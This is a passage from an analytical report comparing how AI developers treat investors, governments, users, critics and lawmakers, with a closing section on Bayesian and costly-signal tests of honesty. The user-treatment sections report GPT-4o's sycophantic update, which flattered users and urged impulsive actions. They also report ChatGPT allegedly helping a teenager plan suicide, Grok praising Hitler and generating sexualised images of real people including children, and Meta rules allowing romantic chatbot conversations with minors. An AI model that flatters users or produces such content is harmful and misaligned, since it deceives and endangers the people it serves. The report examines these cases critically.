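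Investors who received the $70 billion figure with an explanation of the method were not misled. If OpenAI gave them the figure without an explanation, it was paltering, because the figure was accurate but calculated by a method OpenAI did not normally use. If investors calculated the figure themselves, OpenAI was at most at fault for not correcting a wrong impression. The available evidence all comes from unnamed people and does not settle which of these happened. In OpenAI's favour, it gave prospective investors the lower figure while it was still raising money. The funding round it was negotiating could value it at about $1.4 trillion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*.

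Someone had clearly misled the public. On the day of the Financial Times report, the Nasdaq index fell 1.25% and Oracle, which has large contracts with OpenAI, fell 5.5%, according to *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026). People who owned those shares had no access to OpenAI's presentations. A one-line public statement in September that the $70 billion included partners' revenue would have prevented most of the confusion.

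Even the lower number makes OpenAI's revenue look a little better than it is. The Next Web reported in November that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter, a rate of $40 billion a year. Growth during the quarter can explain the difference, but annualised revenue is a good guide to the coming year only if sales don't fall. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November. OpenAI says its revenue is growing rapidly.

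Anthropic's accounting method matters more as more of its revenue comes through partners. Cloud marketplaces supplied 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). If the 6–10% estimate is right, the cloud companies keep about 13–21% of those sales. Investors can now judge the method better from Anthropic's audited accounts than they could from a headline figure.

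### Altman's other investments

At a hearing in May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked Altman whether he made a lot of money. Altman answered that he was paid enough for health insurance and added, "I have no equity in OpenAI." But he had small indirect interests through funds run by Y Combinator and the investment firm Sequoia. He acknowledged this in a December 2024 interview, saying he had sold the Sequoia interest and still had a "tiny sliver" through Y Combinator.

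His answer to the senator was accurate about shares he held directly, and his indirect interests were probably too small to affect his decisions. But the answer would have led a listener to conclude that he had little to gain financially from OpenAI's decisions, which is a bigger problem. In June 2024 the Wall Street Journal valued his holdings in other companies at at least $2.8 billion, and several of those companies did business with OpenAI or hoped to.

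- OpenAI signed a letter of intent in 2019 to buy $51 million of chips from Rain AI, a start-up in which Altman had invested.
- In May 2024 it agreed to pay for content from Reddit, in which he was a large shareholder.
- In January 2026 it agreed to buy more than $10 billion of computing power from Cerebras, another company he had backed.
- The same month it invested in Merge Labs, a brain-interface company that he co-founded.

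Having no direct stake in OpenAI can make these conflicts worse. Suppose a chief executive owns 5% of a supplier and none of his own company. If the company overpays the supplier by $100 million, he gains about $5 million and loses nothing. If he also owned a large stake in the company, he would bear part of its loss.

OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, told the Journal that Altman had been open about his investments and had followed the company's conflict policies. The announcement of the Reddit deal supports this. It disclosed Altman's shareholding and said that Brad Lightcap had led the negotiations and that independent directors had approved the deal. Altman also stepped down as chair of two energy companies, Oklo in 2025 and Helion in 2026, to allow for possible deals with OpenAI. These steps help reduce the conflict of interest, but employees who negotiate with a supplier still know that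 their boss owns part of it. No court or regulator has found that Altman used OpenAI to enrich himself.

OpenAI launched the OpenAI Startup Fund in 2021 to invest in young AI companies, with money from Microsoft and other outside investors. Altman, rather than OpenAI, legally owned the fund's management company. After Axios reported this in February 2024, OpenAI transferred control to Ian Hathaway, a partner at the fund. OpenAI said the original arrangement was temporary, let the fund start quickly, and gave Altman no financial interest.

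If so, Altman did not profit from owning the fund, but he still controlled it, and it carried OpenAI's name. OpenAI's answer does not address Helen Toner's complaint that he had not told the board, because directors needed to know who controlled the fund even if he earned nothing from it.

Elon Musk has had larger and more public conflicts of interest. In January 2026 Tesla agreed to invest $2 billion in xAI, which bought batteries from Tesla. Musk ran both companies at the time. Weeks later SpaceX, which he also controls, acquired xAI. Tesla disclosed its investment to shareholders, as a listed company must. This informed them of the conflict but did not make the other party to the deal independent of Musk.

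### When suppliers are also investors

Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends the money on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales and owns a stake in a company that looks more valuable because it raised money. Nobody has lied, and the developer has real chips. But no outside customer has paid for anything yet, so an investor who treats the sales and the valuation as separate signs of demand is counting the same money twice.

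Some of Anthropic's investors also sell it computing power. Amazon invests in the company and sells Claude through its cloud service, according to Fortune (2026), and Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on that service by April 2036. Anthropic's compute contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all investors in the company, total $269 billion (Rijo, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, 2026).

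The chip supplier Broadcom has committed to take up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes, a form of debt, in place of rent for its chips, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying in cash, so $1 billion of unpaid rent becomes a debt of about $1.09 billion after one year. Because Anthropic defers payment, Broadcom's return depends on Anthropic's success.

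Anthropic had to publish these contracts to list its shares, but it blacked out the chip prices and the revenue targets that can determine part of Google's funding. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with its partners' filings and counted 18 ties, of which only four appeared by name on both sides. Akamai disclosed a commitment from Anthropic worth about $11.6 billion, which Anthropic's prospectus did not attribute to Akamai by name. A missing name does not prove concealment, since a contract that is huge for one company may be minor for the other. Still, an investor who read only Anthropic's prospectus would have missed six of the 18 ties, and one who read only the partners' filings would have missed ten.

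OpenAI has similar arrangements but has not had to publish them. Nvidia, its main chip supplier, has invested in it. AMD, another chipmaker, granted OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at a nominal price as it installs AMD's chips. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that OpenAI's leaked audited accounts for 2025 show close to half of its $34 billion in costs going to Microsoft, one of its largest shareholders. In Europe, the chip-equipment maker ASML is both Mistral's largest shareholder and a customer. ASML announced the investment and the commercial partnership together, which makes that relationship easier to judge.

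### New terms for investors

In its early documents, OpenAI told investors that it might be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", and it capped their profits. If a first-round investor's $10 million stake had grown to $1.5 billion, the cap of 100 times the investment would have limited the investor to $1 billion and given the nonprofit the other $500 million. The recapitalisation of October 2025 removed the caps, so the investor could now keep the full $1.5 billion. In return, the nonprofit received its 26% stake and the right to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

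Investors had pressed OpenAI to restructure. Those who joined the October 2024 funding round could reportedly ask for their money back if it did not do so within two years. OpenAI announced its intention to change the structure ten months before it did so, so it revised its promise openly. But the donors, staff and members of the public who had been counting on very large profits going to the nonprofit were the most likely to lose, and they had no part in the negotiations.

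Just before listing, Anthropic created a single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, held by a company that its seven founders own. The Long-Term Benefit Trust still elects most of the directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes both arrangements on its cover. It also notes that Anthropic's business partners mainly hold non-voting shares.

### OpenAI and Microsoft

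Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI soon needed more computing power than that arrangement could supply. In January 2025 Microsoft accepted a right to match other providers' offers of new capacity in place of exclusivity. It gave up that right in October, and in exchange OpenAI committed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

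The October agreement still restricted which OpenAI products other clouds could sell. In February 2026 OpenAI made a deal with Amazon that tested those limits. OpenAI and Microsoft said jointly that their terms had not changed, but the Financial Times reported in March that Microsoft was considering legal action. In April the two companies rewrote the agreement, and OpenAI can now sell its products through any cloud. Their February statement may well have been accurate when they made it, but they did not say whether they agreed on what the terms meant.

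The gap between public and private language is wider in the clause on AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for its earliest investors. Although companies may define a word however they like in a contract, staff and the public had heard that AGI would end Microsoft's rights to new technology and could not have known that this depended on a profit figure. The April 2026 agreement made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft independent of technical progress.

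The partners also disagreed in public about Microsoft's test of a new version of its Bing search engine in India in late 2022. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in June 2024 that some colleagues believed the new Bing contained an unreleased version of GPT-4, which the companies' joint safety board had not approved. A Microsoft spokesman denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, Microsoft confirmed that the test had used an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed it beforehand.

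Microsoft's admission is strong evidence that the companies bypassed their own procedure. The false denial looks more careless than deliberate, since a spokesman could easily have been unaware of a small test 18 months earlier. OpenAI's directors may not have known about the test either. The New Yorker reported in 2026 that Altman did not mention it at a board meeting and that director Tasha McCauley heard of it from an employee afterwards.

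### The Pentagon's terms

The July 2025 military contracts were worth up to $200 million for each developer. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to seek contracts that allowed "any lawful use" of AI. Anthropic agreed to nearly everything but refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the law had not kept up with AI, which could assemble legally purchased data into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He also argued that current models were too unreliable for weapons that select and attack targets without a person, though he did not object to such weapons in principle. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in either use but that a supplier could not dictate how the military operated. The point about suppliers is a serious argument, since voters can remove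 a government but not a company's managers. But it does not explain why the Pentagon would need to delete limits on uses it did not plan, except to establish who decides.

Anthropic let the 27 February deadline pass. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors. That evening OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work.

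| Developer | Reported or published terms | What it told the public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refused "any lawful use" without two exceptions | Named both exceptions and gave its reasons |
| OpenAI | Accepted "all lawful purposes", with limits tied to law and policy | Said the agreement reflected its own bans on both uses |
| Google | Accepted any lawful government purpose in April 2026, with no veto over military decisions | Said AI should not serve either use without appropriate human oversight |

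Altman's announcement made OpenAI's terms sound like the ones the Pentagon had just refused to give Anthropic. The extract that OpenAI published was weaker. Its ban on the military using the AI to independently direct autonomous weapons applied only where law, regulation or department policy required human control. OpenAI answered that the contract fixed the rules as they stood at signing and that its engineers and technical safeguards would provide further protection.

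A few days later, after criticism, OpenAI added an explicit ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Altman conceded that the rushed deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". In a leaked memo, Amodei called OpenAI's public account "straight up lies", then apologised for the memo's tone. He was a competitor who had just lost the contract, and the published clauses don't support a charge that strong, so OpenAI's first announcement is better described as misleading about how firm the limits were. Critics could show this because OpenAI had published part of the contract.

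Google disclosed less. The Information reported its terms, including wording that the AI "should not be used" for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. This wording is closer to an expectation than a prohibition, especially since another clause denies Google any veto. More than 600 employees had urged the company to refuse classified work, and they would have needed to see the full contract to judge its public assurance.

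In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures against Anthropic, finding that the government had probably retaliated against it for publicly criticising the Pentagon. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second, related designation. Neither decision addressed whether the three companies had described their contracts accurately, and none of them has published its contract in full.

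## How do developers treat users, critics and lawmakers?

Users, small nonprofits and many state legislators have much less leverage to negotiate with an AI developer than large investors or the Pentagon do, so how a company treats them depends more on its own restraint.

### The flattering update

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

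OpenAI trains a model partly by scoring its answers and making high-scoring ones more likely. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the score. People often like answers that agree with them, and OpenAI's early assessment was that adding the clicks, along with other changes, had weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

Before the launch, automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. But some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for a while. It went with the trial users' reaction and released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April it could see the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the old version. On 2 May it said that launching the update had been "the wrong call".

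OpenAI's account was candid in disclosing the testers' doubts, which make the decision look worse and which outsiders would probably never have learned of otherwise. OpenAI also admitted that its release notes had told users too little. But the company already knew of the risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune that OpenAI's published rules for its models have a whole section against sycophancy. OpenAI promised to block future launches over such behaviour even when the measurements look good, and to list known limitations of small updates too.

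### Suicide and the lawsuits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August. According to Fortune, they allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement ahead of safety. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the family says OpenAI uses technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm.

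In their *First Amended Complaint*, Raine and Raine (2025) accuse OpenAI of defective design and failure to warn, among other things. They also allege that OpenAI loosened its rules on suicide in the year before Adam Raine's death so that the model would continue conversations it would once have refused. If this is true, the danger came from a decision and not only from an oversight. Internal documents could confirm or refute the allegation.

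OpenAI responded in November that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and had not caused his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company added that he had told the chatbot his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it. The family alleges that ChatGPT also helped him plan his death, according to ThePrint's *In court, OpenAI says ChatGPT not to blame for teen's death*. Both could be true, so OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT repeatedly directed him to seek help does not refute the family's allegation.

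On the day the family sued, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The company thereby acknowledged the weakness at the centre of the case, but the post does not establish when OpenAI learned of it. In October 2025 the company published an estimate that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI did not have to release this estimate, which helps the people suing the company.

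Court rulings so far have mostly been about procedure. In April 2026 US District Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a suit against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He reasoned that parallel state cases would not resolve all the claims, and he did not decide whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths. More families have sued since. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother's suit over her daughter's death, and the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. These suits are allegations. Their growing number gives OpenAI notice of a possible danger, but it does not prove what the company knew earlier.

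Google has faced similar claims. After her 14-year-old son's suicide, Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury will decide what they knew.

The strongest documentary evidence of what a developer permitted is a set of internal Meta guidelines, parts of which Reuters published in August 2025. The guidelines allowed Meta's chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic, but called the examples that allowed such conversations erroneous and removed them after Reuters asked about them. Reuters reported that Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the guidelines, so it is hard to blame them on one careless employee.

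### A switch already set to "on"

Until August 2025, Anthropic generally did not train its models on consumers' chats. It then told users that it would begin doing so unless they opted out, and that it would keep participants' chats for up to five years instead of 30 days. Existing users saw a notice with a large "Accept" button above a smaller switch for training, which Anthropic had already set to "on".

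Anthropic made the change openly. It announced the change in advance, explained that the data would improve its models and safeguards, and let people change their choice later. The dispute is over consent, because someone who clicked "Accept" to get back to work may have agreed to five years of storage without noticing. Anthropic could have avoided this doubt by leaving the switch off by default or requiring people to choose.

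Even careful users cannot fully control who sees their chats. In November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give newspapers 20 million anonymised chat logs for a copyright case. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds but failed to explain what risk remained under the court's protective order, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025).

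### Grok's harmful output

Before Grok's posts about South Africa, an unauthorised change to its instructions had led to political censorship in February 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. In July Grok praised Hitler on X, Musk's social network. xAI apologised within days, and this time it blamed outdated instructions rather than a rogue employee. The instructions had been active for 16 hours and had encouraged Grok not to worry about offending people.

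xAI handled a larger problem worse. From late December 2025, users had Grok edit photos of real women, and some children, into sexualised images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, around 23,000 of which appeared to show children. On 9 January xAI limited image generation on X to paying customers. Several days later it said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

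Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors. His denial did not address most of the complaint, because a sexualised image need not show nudity. xAI's press office sent reporters an automatic reply accusing the media of lying. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within four days of release, while xAI first acted two weeks after the problem began, by restricting the feature to people who paid for it.

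### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy came to Nathan Calvin's home at dinnertime with a subpoena from OpenAI, which was demanding documents for its court fight with Musk. Calvin was general counsel of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit with three full-time staff. Field (2025) reports in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* that Tyler Johnston, founder and only employee of the watchdog Midas Project, learned of his subpoena from a roommate's text. OpenAI also subpoenaed the campaign group Eko, the legal nonprofit LASST and the Future of Life Institute, among others. The institute therefore had its own dispute with OpenAI when it graded the company, and Encode's founder sat on the institute's grading panel.

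Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #15*, a hostile commentary, reproduces the nine requests sent to Calvin, which OpenAI's Jason Kwon had published himself. Several ask about Musk, for example whether he had given Encode money or helped to found it. Others go much further:

- documents showing every source of Encode's funding, with amounts and dates;
- all documents about OpenAI's governance or any change to it;
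- all documents about SB 53, a California AI safety bill that legislators were still debating when the subpoena arrived.

OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask about Musk. It had filed counterclaims accusing him of trying to take the company down (OpenAI, 2025), so evidence that he was secretly paying its critics would have been relevant. He had publicly given the Future of Life Institute $10 million a decade earlier. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of his arguments, and Kwon said its funding was "not fully disclosed". Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, accused the groups of dodging questions about their funding, according to The Decoder.

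The recipients say they would gladly have answered that question. Calvin said Musk had never funded Encode or spoken to it. Goldman (2025) reports in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* that Johnston said he would have replied "man I wish", but OpenAI had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had spoken to about its restructuring. Encode refused to hand over documents, and Calvin said OpenAI never replied.

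Kwon called the subpoenas routine. He argued that lawyers normally ask for "all" documents and then negotiate, and that the rest of the text made clear the focus was Musk. Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, disagreed. He pointed out that Encode was not a party to the case and that its brief already included funding information. The Midas Project, LASST and Eko had filed no brief. The groups had all campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring.

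Both sides accept the wording of the requests, so their breadth is well established, but the motive is unclear. OpenAI's leaders may have wanted to frighten critics, or they may have failed to supervise aggressive outside lawyers. The recipients face the same cost either way. If answering takes a lawyer 50 hours at $500 an hour, a group with three employees has to pay $25,000 after criticising a company then worth about half a trillion dollars. A request limited to money from Musk would have served OpenAI's stated purpose.

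Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly of the subpoenas that "this doesn't seem great", and said that the comment might put his career at risk. He contrasted the subpoenas with the exit agreements, which OpenAI had corrected once they became public. Kwon defended the subpoenas.

A court has made a worse finding against Musk's side. In 2023 X, which xAI later bought, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over its research on hate speech. A federal judge dismissed the suit in March 2024, writing that it was about "punishing the Defendants for their speech". X appealed.

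### What companies told legislators

The table compares developers' positions on five measures, based mainly on the Future of Life Institute's record up to June 2026. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed, would have required safety precautions for the largest models. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are milder laws that focus on disclosure. Pre-emption means that a federal law overrides state laws.

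| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) | EU AI Act | Federal pre-emption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sought changes, then gave cautious support | Endorsed | No position recorded | No position recorded | Opposed in 2025, though it prefers federal rules |
| OpenAI | Opposed | No formal position; sought exemptions | No position recorded | Lobbied to weaken duties on general-purpose models | Supported |
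| Google | Opposed | Opposed through a trade group | Opposed through trade groups | Opposed calling general-purpose models high-risk | Called for federal leadership |
| Meta | Opposed | No position recorded | Its trade groups opposed it | Lobbied for lighter duties and open-source exemptions | Lobbied for a ban on state laws, the Financial Times reported |

A company can support regulation and oppose a particular bill without hypocrisy. In May 2023, Altman asked the US Senate for federal licensing and outside audits. When OpenAI opposed SB 1047 the next year, it argued that the federal government should handle such risks, which was consistent with that request. But in 2025 Altman told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. Because he said this publicly, it was an open change of mind rather than a deception, but it makes his 2023 testimony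 a weaker reason to trust OpenAI.

OpenAI's private lobbying in Europe is harder to reconcile with its public statements. In June 2023, while Altman was touring the world calling for regulation, TIME published a paper that OpenAI had given EU officials in 2022. In it, OpenAI argued that general-purpose models such as GPT-3 were not inherently high-risk and that the rules should apply to particular uses. Altman had told senators that sufficiently powerful models themselves needed licences. The two positions are compatible if he thought GPT-3 fell well below that level, or changed his mind after GPT-4, but his audiences in 2023 heard only the request for more regulation.

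The clearest conflict concerns SB 53. The Decoder reported that Kwon said OpenAI "did not oppose" the bill and had only offered comments on harmonisation. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that the company had "worked to improve" it. In August 2025 OpenAI had urged Governor Gavin Newsom to treat a developer as compliant if it had a safety agreement with a US federal agency or had joined the EU's code of practice. OpenAI had already done both, so its proposal would have let it satisfy the state's rules without doing anything new.

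OpenAI published that letter, so it did not hide its position. Kwon's statement is true in the sense that OpenAI never formally opposed the bill, but it would mislead a listener who had not read the letter, which makes it a palter. In OpenAI's favour, both it and Anthropic endorsed SB 315, an Illinois frontier safety bill, in 2026. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, opposed that bill.

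Trade groups let a company oppose a bill without using its own name. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, says AI "can and should be regulated", and Demis Hassabis has compared its risks to climate change. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told a 2025 summit that the biggest risk could be missing out. Google's lobbying fits Pichai's view, so Legg's and Hassabis's statements, even if sincere, are a poor guide to what the company will ask of legislators.

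Meta's leaders have mostly played down extreme risks, so its opposition to strict rules contradicts their statements less. The same is true of Mistral. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, dismisses talk of extreme risk as a distraction and signed a 2025 letter asking the EU to delay parts of its AI Act. Musk, who has warned about AI for more than a decade, publicly backed SB 1047 although it would have covered xAI. Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, but there is no public record of his company pressing for such a law.

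### Money for elections

A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates.

| Recipient | Main donors | Amount | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna, $12.5 million each | $75.5 million raised by 31 March 2026 | Lighter rules under one national framework |
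| Public First Action | Anthropic | $20 million from Anthropic, February 2026 | Candidates who support AI safeguards |
| Meta's own super PACs | Meta | $65 million planned, The New York Times reported in February 2026 | State candidates friendly to the industry |

The figures for Leading the Future come from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. The four named donors gave $75 million, about 99% of the total. The Future of Life Institute's figure is higher, at more than $125 million, and probably includes pledges. Citation Needed, which tracks political money, notes that an affiliate called Build American AI does not have to name its donors.

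*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analysed election filings up to late October. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises that analysis, reports that the networks around Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this on one candidate, Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act and lost a Democratic primary for Congress in New York. Leading the Future still had $34 million in October. It had also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules. The group did not respond to Sledge's request for comment. In November, most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

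Spending money on elections is legal and not dishonest in itself, but voters need to know who is paying and why. One advertisement from Leading the Future's network attacked Bores over his former job at Palantir, whose software immigration agents use. NOTUS lists Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, among Leading the Future's main donors in 2025, so the donors probably opposed Bores for some reason other than his work there.

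Lehane says OpenAI does not fund super PACs, which is accurate as far as the filings show, since the Brockmans gave their own money. But Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president and has described his political giving as serving its mission. Fortune reported that the super PAC they funded promised at its launch to oppose politicians it saw as holding back the industry, and the Future of Life Institute says its targets include mandatory testing before release. OpenAI can therefore endorse a safety bill in Illinois while its president pays to defeat the legislator who wrote a similar one in New York. Anthropic and Meta gave in their own names, which makes it easier to hold them responsible for how the money is spent.

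### Do the rules Anthropic supports favour Anthropic?

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "regulatory capture", meaning using fear to obtain rules that protect it from competition. Mensch similarly accuses large developers of exaggerating existential risk to lock out smaller competitors.

A fixed compliance cost does take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If complying with a law costs $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion spends 0.02% of it, while a start-up with $50 million spends 20%. But SB 53 puts its heaviest duties only on developers of very large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the start-up would be exempt from them, and the smallest company subject to them would spend at most 2%. If these bills protected established companies, Google and Meta had more reason to support them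 than Anthropic, which is much smaller. Yet Google and Meta or their trade groups opposed most of the bills.

Anthropic may gain from a rule that requires what it already does. It first published a safety framework two years before California's SB 53 made such documents compulsory, so the law required little change. It has a clearer interest in tighter export controls on advanced chips, which it has lobbied for. These controls slow Chinese competitors such as DeepSeek, though there is also a national security case for them.

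Anthropic has been less keen on rules that would bind it more tightly. In July 2024 it asked California to remove the state's power under SB 1047 to act against a developer before any harm occurred. It argued that rigid rules would be premature in a new field. That argument is reasonable, but the change would also have shielded Anthropic from early enforcement. In February 2026, the month it gave $20 million to Public First Action, it withdrew its promise to pause even if other developers did not, and said the whole industry needed common rules. It is consistent to want a law because voluntary restraint is too great a disadvantage, but Anthropic could support that position more convincingly by backing a bill that let a regulator delay Anthropic's next model.

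## Which practices indicate honesty or manipulation?

The five largest Western developers all publish a safety framework and say they take safety seriously. Outsiders can infer little about a developer's honesty from either practice, because a dishonest developer could do both almost as easily as an honest one. A practice is evidence of honesty or manipulation only to the extent that honest and dishonest developers differ in how likely they are to adopt it.

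### Putting numbers on it

Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability, turns this idea into arithmetic:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds someone gave that a developer was honest before seeing the practice, and the posterior odds are the odds they should give afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the chance that an honest developer would adopt the practice, divided by the chance that a dishonest one would.

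Suppose an investor thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer is honest. (All the numbers here are invented.) If 90% of honest developers and 80% of dishonest ones publish a whistleblowing policy, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and seeing the policy raises the investor's estimate from 50% to about 53%. If 60% of honest developers but only 10% of dishonest ones let all their former staff criticise them, the ratio is 6, and seeing this practice alone raises the estimate from 50% to about 86%.

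The absence of a practice is also evidence. If 10% of honest developers and 20% of dishonest ones would publish no policy, a developer that publishes none drops from a 50% chance of being honest to about 33%. When nearly all developers follow a practice, skipping it can therefore lower that chance much more than following it raises it. An investor who began at 10% would reach only 40% after learning that the developer had freed its former staff, so two reasonable people can see the same evidence and still disagree.

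Nobody has measured these ratios for AI developers, but Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, measured one for websites. TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites. It had certified 874 of 516,183 trustworthy sites (0.17%) and 50 of 13,198 untrustworthy ones (0.38%). That is a likelihood ratio of about 0.45, so sites with the seal were less likely to be trustworthy than sites without it. TRUSTe relied largely on sites' own assessments. BBBOnLine's stricter seal had a ratio of about 2.4, but BBBOnLine had certified only three untrustworthy sites, too few for a reliable estimate.

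TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings when an early version of the study appeared, saying that it turned away 12% of applicants and required changes from every applicant it accepted. Those figures show TRUSTe's effort rather than its results. A better reason for caution about the findings is that Edelman took the safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company he advised, and SiteAdvisor tested for things that TRUSTe's rules did not cover, such as junk mail.

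The seal also seems to have become a less reliable sign of trustworthiness as more sites received it. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy by the later ratings, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006. Safety frameworks could also become less reliable signs if customers and governments reward companies for having one without checking its contents.

### Cheap talk

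Economists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send and does not bind the sender. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that such a message can still be informative when the two sides want roughly the same thing or deal with each other repeatedly. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that these messages carry less information as the two sides' interests diverge, and none once they diverge far enough.

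Suppose a developer knows whether its new model is dangerous, and a regulator will delay any model the developer calls dangerous. A delay would cost the developer $50 million. If releasing a dangerous model would cost it only $10 million in expected damages, the developer gains by calling every model safe, so the regulator learns nothing from that claim. If the expected damages are $200 million, the developer gains by telling the truth, so the regulator can believe what it says.

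A good reputation makes a developer's unverified claims more believable, but it also gives a dishonest developer a reason to behave well for a while. *The Confidence Game* (2026) traces this idea to work from 1982 on people who imitate honest communicators so that others will trust them later. Years of accurate statements about small matters are therefore only moderate evidence that a statement is true when billions of dollars depend on it.

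### Four kinds of costly signal

Costly signals are more informative because a party that lacked the claimed intention would lose too much by sending them. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies four kinds of costly signal to AI. The four kinds differ in when the sender bears the cost and whether that cost depends on the sender keeping its word.

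| Kind | When the developer pays | AI example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying one's hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public promise to test every model before release | The developer can word the promise vaguely or revise it |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Building a large testing facility | The facility may mostly serve product development |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | Letting outsiders verify its use of chips year after year | It can collect the praise at the start and stop paying quietly |
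| Reducible costs | Now, but it recovers some of the money by keeping its word | Research that makes models easier to interpret | The research may pay for itself commercially |

A reducible cost is one that a developer can partly recover later if it behaves as it claims to. Suppose interpretability research costs $100 million but later saves $80 million on safety checks for a developer that actually checks its models. The net cost is $20 million for a careful developer and the full $100 million for a careless one, so the careless one is less likely to fund the research. But if the research also makes either developer's products worth $120 million more, both would fund it, and outsiders couldn't infer from the spending whether a developer is careful.

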